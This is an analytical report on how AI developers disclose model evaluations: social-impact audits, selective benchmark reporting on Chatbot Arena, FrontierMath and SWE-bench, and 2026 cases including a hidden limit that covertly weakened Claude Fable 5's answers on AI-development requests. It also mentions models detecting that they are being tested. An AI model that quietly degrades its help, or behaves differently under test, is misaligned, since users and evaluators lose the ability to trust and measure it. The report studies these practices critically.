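An earlier study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared what developers and outsiders report about bias, privacy, energy use and other effects on society. It covered 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly by independent researchers. Reuel's team scored the detail on each of seven topics from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (results with enough explanation to interpret them). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The study's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the release reports, so the 0.77 presumably includes what developers published later.

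The comparison exaggerates the difference in care between developers and outside researchers. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies covered it, while a release report scored 0 for every topic it skipped. The developers' average score of 0.56 is more informative than the gap. It means that a typical release report either ignored a topic or mentioned it only vaguely.

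Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Their figures support this conclusion much better for environmental costs than for bias. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Bias scores fluctuated, and in the third quarter of 2025 they were higher than in any quarter of 2024.

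The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, providing rare evidence about motives. One said of environmental reporting that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Others blamed a lack of good methods, particularly for privacy and for the working conditions of people who label data. When a topic is missing, readers therefore can't tell whether the developer hid a result or nobody ran the test. Economic theory expects silence to persist under this kind of uncertainty.

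Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing a released model for bias, but they depend on the developer to disclose how much energy training used or what it paid data labellers. Only 8% of the release reports covered working conditions.

### Longer documents in 2026

Developers have replaced most of the models in these audits, and some developers now publish much more. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) compared 22 model and system cards in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, published on the website Free Systems in September. The cards totaled about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, which would take more than two hours to read at 240 words a minute. xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 Index, had by then published its first extensive card, for Grok 4.6.

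Longer cards haven't made models easy to compare. Some consist mostly of ability scores, while others devote more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. The number of measurements ranges from a handful to dozens. Developers who report the same benchmark may have used different versions of it, let their models use different tools or allowed different amounts of reasoning. Campsie and colleagues add that leading models now score so close to the maximum on several benchmarks that the differences between their scores mean little.

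The audits don't treat a developer's use of its own tests as a sign of bad faith. A developer may invent a test because the existing ones no longer measure what it cares about. Some disclosures also weaken the developer's own evidence. For example, Anthropic reports that its models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which it notes makes the results a less reliable guide to their behavior in ordinary use.

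Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful information about each model into a summary the size of a Pokémon card. A summary that short would help many readers, but its writer has to leave out even more than the developer did.

### Guesses in place of missing figures

When developers withhold a figure, outsiders often estimate it. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine points for computing power in the 2025 Index. Google also declined to give the number of operations used in training, arguing that competitors and attackers could combine it with other details to work out the company's methods. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models believed to have used the most computing power. This observation relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI because the developers had not published the real figures.

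In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had usually been too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Overestimating the computing power used for a model gives people a wrong idea of why it is good, though not necessarily of how good it is, since they can still see what it does. Suppose outsiders believe that a developer used ten times as much computing power as for its previous model, when it used only twice as much. They will credit the hardware with an improvement that came mostly from better methods. They may also conclude that a competitor with fewer chips could not build anything similar, and so expect others to take longer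 to catch up than they will.

Readers can't assume the worst about a missing figure of this kind, because a large number might be a sign of either a powerful model or an inefficient developer. Outsiders can learn from Kaplan's ceiling which way they had erred, but not by how much.

### What a low score means

Developers can fairly reply that their documents contain a lot that outsiders can check, and that a developer that published nothing would have escaped this criticism. Reed and colleagues could show what the easier virology test had hidden because OpenAI stated which format it had used, and they could compare Gemini with human experts because Google had published the model's scores. Some people do read the long documents closely. Campsie and colleagues point to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of individual cards are often book-length.

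A company can also score low despite having published relevant information. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search the documents of the six companies that had not submitted reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human researchers had overlooked. Some disclosures earn no points because the checklist doesn't cover them. For example, OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health, but it gets no points for this.

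A low score does not show that a developer meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive position, and companies in other industries keep trade secrets too. Claims that information must be withheld for security need more scrutiny. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues judge that this level of detail poses little or no security risk.

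An audit's individual items reveal more about a developer's choices than its total score does. If a developer publishes no comparison with human experts, perhaps nobody had tested any. But a developer always knows whose computers it used, so OpenAI was withholding information it had when it stopped naming its supplier in 2025. It may have had a sound commercial reason, and the omission probably misled few people about what its models could do.

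## Measurements of selective benchmark reporting

A developer can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which version of a model to test, which benchmark to quote, how to word the instructions or how many tries to count. Document audits rarely catch this, but a few researchers have measured it more directly, mostly by running tests themselves. The best-known study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and could then release whichever scored best.

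### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a strength θ, so that:

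P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts each strength θ to a score of 1000 + 400 log₁₀ θ. A model that leads by 400 points should win ten times for every loss. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead only about 52%.

The method assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample of how people would judge it, but even a fair sample involves some luck. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a score is typically off by about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. A single model's score is as likely to be too high as too low. But a developer that tests several versions and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck, so the score it keeps will be too high on average. Publishing only the best three of ten test results has the same effect.

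### How much choosing the best version adds

Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories. These counts rely on the models' own answers, and the researchers couldn't identify the developers of another 14. They also couldn't see the private models' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained from its tests.

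The paper estimates the possible gain with a simulation that draws each version's true score from a bell curve centred on 1200 and picks the highest. In the main text, picking the best of ten versions adds about 100 points, but an appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of only about 50 points from twenty versions. The result depends almost entirely on how much the versions differ. A gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty implies about 27.

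The table shows the expected gain in points under each assumption, along with the gain from luck alone if all the versions are identical and receive 3,000 votes each.

| Versions tested | Identical versions | Standard deviation of 27 | Standard deviation of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 41 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 50 | 121 |
| 27 | 13 | 54 | 130 |
| 50 | 14 | 60 | 146 |

The gains for identical versions are errors and would disappear if the site collected enough new votes. The larger gains are mostly real, because the simulation picks a version that voters prefer. If twenty versions differ with a standard deviation of 27 points and each gets 3,000 votes, luck accounts for only about 3 points of the winner's lead over the average version. The simulation therefore doesn't show that private testing inflates a model's score by 50 or 100 points.

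Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The experiment illustrates the effect, but two pairs are too few to measure its usual size.

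Most of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies the study criticises. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation's spread was chosen arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises a score by about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. This is close to the 14 points in the table for identical versions, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck raises a score, but they disagree about whether to count the rest of the gain as a distortion.

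LMArena also objected that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error, about 27 points for one and 20 for the other. If these are standard 95% margins, chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a third of the time. But this supports the researchers' argument, because they knew the two entries were the same model and were arguing that a developer allowed to choose between two scores can keep the luckier one.

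The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Some developers may still not have realised what the policy allowed, and LMArena promised to state explicitly that they could test several versions.

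In an earlier reply, the operators said they designed the policy to stop developers from just reporting their highest test score, because the site published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other results unpublished. He added that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing at building useful models.

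LMArena's strongest argument for private testing is that it helps developers find their best model, which also benefits users. This holds as long as the site's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. If voters reward a chatty style, for example, a developer can gain many points without making the model more useful to a company's accountants. The ranking would still show what voters liked, but it would be a poor guide for the accountants.

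Singh and colleagues ran a separate experiment that suggests how a model could get better at the Arena without getting better in general. They trained three copies of a small model on data with different shares of Arena data, then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

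LMArena objected that an AI judge rather than human voters had decided these comparisons. The objection is fair, so the doubled win rate does not reliably predict the gain on the real site. The experiment still shows that training on questions like a benchmark's can greatly improve results on similar questions without improving results on another test.

### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download, which ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

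Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained the models on test questions. But in an interview that Ars Technica published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes this remark and his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

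Suppose one version of a model scores 90% on a conversation test and 60% on a coding test, while another scores 70% and 85%. A developer could publish a table showing 90% for conversation and 85% for coding. Both scores would be accurate, but no customer could get a model that achieved both. Branford and Kraft call the episode an admitted manipulation. That is a little strong, because it rests on a short remark by someone who had left the company, and the words they quote don't say which benchmarks were affected. However, the Arena score is a documented example of the practice he described, since it belonged to a different version from the one Meta released for download.

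The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires a developer that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that it intends to release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until Arena can retest it. It also removes any model that isn't publicly available within two weeks of the score's release. These rules would make a repeat of the Llama 4 episode much harder.

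Arena also labels scores that luck may have inflated. An earlier version of the LMArena policy marked a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, although picking the best of ten identical versions inflates the score about two thirds as much as picking the best of fifty. The policy described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* has no such threshold and marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

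New votes gradually reduce the error that luck introduced into a score. If the site combines 3,000 votes from before release with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original error remains. Counting only the new votes would remove it at once.

Developers can still test several versions and learn the results in private. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to permanently publish every version's score and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy includes neither proposal. Readers who don't know how many versions a developer tried can't estimate how much selection raised the developer's score.

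### FrontierMath and o3

The scores of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath raised similar questions about which version of a model a score applies to. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, while other models could solve less than 2%.

OpenAI had paid to create the benchmark. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its model on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI had held back for checking.

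When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had emphasised when it announced the model in December 2024. OpenAI's chart in December had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model between the announcement and the release, partly to make it cheaper to run.

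The gap between 25% and 10% is not good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Such training would probably have helped the released model too, and differences in computing power, software and problems could explain the gap on their own. The secrecy about funding also did harm, because readers who thought the benchmark was fully independent had no reason to ask what OpenAI had seen. But Epoch AI published the lower score despite taking OpenAI's money, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

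The 25% score came from an earlier version of o3 running with a great deal of computing power, so customers were wrong to treat it as a measure of the product they could buy in April 2025. Both scores are now out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a set of problems with known answers can no longer show the limits of the best systems' mathematical ability.

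### Choosing the prompt

A developer can also change a score by rewording the instructions it gives the model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this for embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. MTEB, their main public benchmark, uses one instruction per task, which may come from the benchmark or the model's developer.

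In May 2026 the researchers reported tests of six models on 11 tasks, including searching documents and classifying tweets. They had AI models write about 40 plausible instructions for each task, checked that these made sense, and compared the published score with the range of scores the instructions produced. Most of the models had published scores above the median, so a user who wrote their own sensible instruction would usually get a worse result than the published one.

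Some published scores were too low. The BGE family of models did much worse with the standard instruction for classifying tweets than with most of the alternatives. Such errors are hard to explain as marketing, and they suggest that many developers use the instruction they are given. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development without meaning to exaggerate.

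For a typical task, the standard deviation across instructions was 2% to 6% of the average score. Suppose a model averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 4%, or 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model will score about 65 with the best of 40 instructions. For some combinations of model and task, the variation was 30% to 45% of the average.

These differences can change a ranking. One of the BGE models rose from fifth to third when it used its best instructions and its competitors kept their published scores. Any of the six models could come first, including the one that had been last, if it had its best instructions and all the others had their worst. Developers do not control their competitors' instructions on the public ranking, so the rise from fifth to third is the better guide to what a developer could achieve there. But a company that runs its own comparison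 for an advertisement chooses the instructions for every model.

A high score from a well-chosen instruction becomes misleading when readers assume that any reasonable wording would do as well. If the developer publishes the instruction, customers can copy it and may get the same result. The study tested only small, freely available models on English text, so it doesn't show how often developers of large chatbots report scores from well-chosen instructions.

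### Choosing the benchmark

People often treat one good score as evidence of a much broader ability. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers published results on eight coding tasks, five of which involved fixing reported problems in existing software, and summarised them as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". An independent blog then cited the model's score of 67% on SWE-bench, against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as a sign that Chinese models were winning.

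SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported by users of 12 software projects. Nearly half come from Django, which programmers use to build websites. The researchers reasoned that if training a model for SWE-bench made it better at programming in general, the model should at least get better at other work on Django. They gave new Django tasks to seven public models that other teams had trained to fix SWE-bench-style problems. The models had to write a missing piece of code, complete a half-written piece and repair a broken one.

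The training brought little or no improvement on these tasks or on a separate set of programming puzzles. The models' rankings on SWE-bench also often differed from their rankings on the new tasks. Shibaev and colleagues gave the models only one attempt and none of the supporting software that coding agents normally use, so the results may understate what the models could do in practice. They accept that the leading general-purpose models have clearly improved at programming, partly on the evidence of the gains their developers report on many different tests. Their criticism applies mainly to models trained for one kind of problem and then described as better at coding.

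### A search for gaming that found little

The strongest evidence against widespread distortion comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one scale. Their method assumes that a model's score depends on its general capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a number α for how sharply scores rise with capability:

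score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues then looked for signs that developers had trained their models for particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. If developers were gaming these benchmarks, their models should seem more capable on them than on others. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten that none of the eight developers had reported, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

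Models seemed slightly more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks, by 0.12 units. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals about two or three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. The random groups often differed by as much, with p-values ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

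This is useful evidence that published benchmarks don't, in general, greatly exaggerate the abilities of AI models, but it doesn't rule out moderate exaggeration. With so few benchmarks, the difference would probably have had to be one and a half to two times as large, or roughly four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The researchers had also tried to leave out models that were heavily tuned for a single benchmark, so the data contained fewer of the models most likely to have inflated scores. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study, and two of its employees co-wrote it.

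The test was also poorly suited to finding a developer that omits its own weak results. It classifies a benchmark as optimized-for if any developer has reported a score on it. If one company publishes its score on a coding benchmark and a competitor leaves out a bad score, the benchmark counts as optimized-for even for the competitor. If an outsider has measured the competitor's bad score, that score lowers the competitor's results on the optimized-for benchmarks, which hides the pattern the researchers were looking for. If nobody else has measured it, the score is missing from the data.

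A better test would examine each developer separately. Researchers could use the S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on every benchmark, then check whether the model scores lower than predicted on the benchmarks its developer left out. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. These differences may reflect real strengths and weaknesses, but each company could make its models look better by reporting only the benchmarks that favor them.

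Such a test is possible only where outsiders have measured the scores that developers left out, and Reuel and colleagues' database of published results showed that they seldom have. Until outsiders measure more of these scores, Ho and colleagues' result is compatible with a good deal of selective reporting by individual companies.

### One try or every try

Even when the model, benchmark and instructions are fixed, a developer has to decide what counts as success. Shibaev and colleagues note that results on short programming problems typically use a measure called pass@k, often with k set to one. Under pass@k, a model gets k tries at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any try works. A stricter measure would require every try to work.

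Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, regardless of its other tries. It scores 97% with one try per question. With five tries, it scores almost 100% if one right answer is enough, but only about 86% if all five must be right. The gap would usually be smaller in practice, because a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again.

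Someone who can check the answers and ask again may reasonably rely on the highest of these figures, but a company that lets a model process thousands of forms without supervision also needs to know the lowest.

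## Two cases of partly disclosed capability

A developer also decides how much of a model's ability the public can use or hear about. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user, then dropped the secrecy within days after an outcry. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. The secrecy in June was hard to defend, but the secrecy in December was much easier to defend, and a British government agency had also confirmed the discovery.

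### A limit that users could not see

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. When a filter detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

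The 319-page card also described a safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, such as designing machine learning chips or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would still answer the request rather than pass it to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked.

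Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received every weakened answer, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. The figure would be 3% if they sent 1% of all traffic.

In the passage that Willison reproduced, Anthropic justified the limit by pointing to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It added that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break the rule. In the revised card, Anthropic explains its underlying worry that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, and admits that it is unsure how severe this risk is. These are reasons for limiting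 the model's help, but they don't explain why users shouldn't know about the limit.

### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers began objecting within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. The critics included at least one former Anthropic employee and people who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, was among the harshest. Yet in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though they were frustrating, and mainly criticized the hidden limit.

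Goldman's article, dated 10 June, already includes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". The next day, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quoted a fuller explanation from the company's developer account. Starting that week, Anthropic's apps would openly pass flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8. Programmers using the model through Anthropic's API, its interface for other software, would get a refusal with a reason. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the original policy a serious mistake and noted that Anthropic had fixed it within 48 hours.

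The hidden limit had little time to affect anyone. On 12 June the US government restricted Fable 5 for a separate reason, which was that its cybersecurity safeguards could be bypassed. Users around the world regained access on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, and a robust safeguard takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard catches by mistake. The company warned that users might see more false positives now that the safeguard was visible.

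This is still a weak defence. Anthropic had made its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visible, even though people have at least as much reason to probe those. Hiding the limit also prevented customers from checking the claim about false positives. Users of the visible filters were soon posting examples online, which Lambert took as a sign that the filters were too sensitive. A researcher whose harmless request had triggered the hidden limit would have received a bad answer without knowing why.

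Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and added a change log. According to the log, the safeguard now triggers a switch to an Opus model. The log also lists the sections that changed as a result. In a later section, Anthropic explains that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. But it does not mention, there or in the log, that users could not see the first version at work, which was what people had objected to. The log does link to a post from the developers' account, presumably the one with the apology. The rewritten description does not replace the 0.03% figure with an estimate of how much traffic the visible version affects.

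### Inability or a hidden limit

The researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that outside evaluators could no longer tell whether Fable 5 was unable to do something or a hidden limit had held it back. Suppose an evaluator gives the model 100 problems in AI research and it solves 40. The evaluator can't tell whether the model is able to solve only 40% of such problems, or is able to solve 80% but the limit ruined half of its attempts.

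If the switch to another model is visible, the evaluator can see that Fable 5 attempted only 50 of the problems and solved 40 of them. The evaluator still can't tell how it would have done on the other 50, which may have been harder, but does know that 40% doesn't measure Fable 5's ability.

The small share of affected traffic would not have reassured these evaluators, because anyone testing a model's skill at AI research sends the requests that the limit targeted. Their results also matter for safety. Anthropic had introduced the limit because it worried that models were becoming able to speed up AI development, and the limit would have made that ability look weaker in outside tests.

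Some outsiders had better access. The revised card states that Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of its models, and that tests by the research group METR supported Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 is well short of automating AI research. Other readers had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Customers could instead expect too much of the product. The card's summary of ability scores compares the two forms of the model on only four benchmarks, where Fable 5 trails by 0 to 3.7 points. For the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, the summary lists 46.1 for Mythos 5 and no score for Fable 5. When a Fable 5 user's question sets off the biology filter, the answer comes from Opus 4.8, which scored 40. Anthropic labels which form it tested, so a careful reader can work this out.

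Even visible switching makes a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Evaluators who missed that entry would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

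In the example with 100 problems, counting the 50 refusals as failures gives a score of 40%, and leaving them out gives 80%. If Opus 4.8 answers the refused problems and gets half right, the score is 65%. The 40% figure suits a customer who has no other model, the 65% figure suits one who will use the fallback, and the 80% figure describes Fable 5 on the problems it is allowed to attempt. The same article concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is slightly overstated, since an evaluator who can see each switch to Opus 4.8 can publish all three figures. But the article is right that Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so any of these scores may soon be out of date.

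### Whether this was transparency washing

Anthropic's critics learned about the hidden limit from a paragraph in Anthropic's own card. A company that wanted to look open while concealing the limit would have left that paragraph out. The change log places it in the card's introduction, although Goldman describes it as buried. The card is not transparency washing under the narrower definition, which requires an omission.

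The product itself is harder to defend, because very few users read a 319-page card and the others had only the model's answers to go on. Fable 5's other safeguards made this worse. Because Anthropic showed users a notice whenever the cybersecurity filter was triggered, they had good reason to think that no notice meant no interference.

People who had read the card knew about the limit but could not tell which answers it had weakened, so they could not calibrate their trust well. The sensible response was to distrust every poor answer about AI development, including those the limit had not affected. Some readers also misunderstood the passage. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* told subscribers that the hidden safeguard would direct requests to a less capable model, although the card had ruled that out.

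The same newsletter reports the suspicion that Anthropic mainly wanted to stop its model from helping competitors. Anthropic had described its concern about accelerating other developers in a risk report in February, four months before the release, so it did not invent the reason in June. However, the limit also served its commercial interest, and nothing in the public record shows which mattered more. Anthropic made the limit visible but kept it, while Willison would have preferred the company to drop it.

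So the charge of transparency washing mostly fails, but Anthropic can fairly be criticized for telling the public about a policy while hiding each use of it from the person affected. The outcry may also have discouraged other developers from disclosing such policies. A contributor to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that after such a reception, companies might go straight to undisclosed sabotage. Being exposed would probably damage trust in them more than announcing the policy would, as it did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but an undisclosed limit would also be much harder to find.

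### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The second case involves post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of the methods in use today. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* had described two other attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

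On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (2026) disclosed something different, that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Its notice urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, but did not name the companies or the algorithms.

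Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement identifying themselves as the companies. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

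The case for withholding the methods is strong. A software company can often repair a flaw within days and then describe it safely, but replacing cryptography takes years. The NCSC gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems. The NSA warns that some devices may be impossible to update after purchase, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Publishing a working method could therefore expose messages that people have already sent, which no later upgrade can protect.

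The companies also disclosed what most people need in order to act, since the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever algorithms are weak. That remedy suggests that the weak algorithms are among those the new standards are meant to replace. Naming them would help organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look.

This kind of secrecy may not last. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, others could too, and the companies point out in their joint statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Their refusal to give dates is harder to justify than their refusal to give methods. A date might reveal which model was involved, but it seems unlikely to help anyone break a cipher. Without dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they claim.

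### What a trusted outsider adds

Sceptics had reason to doubt the first reports, since AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms in current use and was unrelated to the theoretical attack announced that Monday. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

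The NCSC doesn't sell AI models and would damage its reputation by endorsing a false alarm. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the discovery is real. Suppose also that the agency would call it valid 95% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the confirmation raises the reader's estimate to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%.

That calculation assumes the agency could have spotted a mistake. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from Martin's report whether British experts had repeated the work. If the agency was mostly passing on the American view, it might have called a mistaken discovery valid 60% of the time. The reader's estimate would then rise only to about 61%. The truth probably lies between these made-up cases, since the NCSC has its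 own cryptographic expertise and Whitehouse's wording was firm.

Whitehouse also confirmed less than the companies claimed in their joint statement. He spoke two days before they published it, and he told journalists to ask the NSA who had made the discovery. The companies themselves later connected their findings to the NSA's notice. He spoke of a single discovery, while they described weaknesses that two teams had found separately. He did not vouch for how quickly the companies had reported their findings or how well they were guarding them.

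Nor did anyone confirm how much of the work the AI models did. The joint statement credits researchers who were testing the models. A reader could reasonably picture either a model that broke a cipher almost unaided or a team of experts using a model as an assistant. This is probably the largest gap in the statement for a public trying to judge what AI can do.

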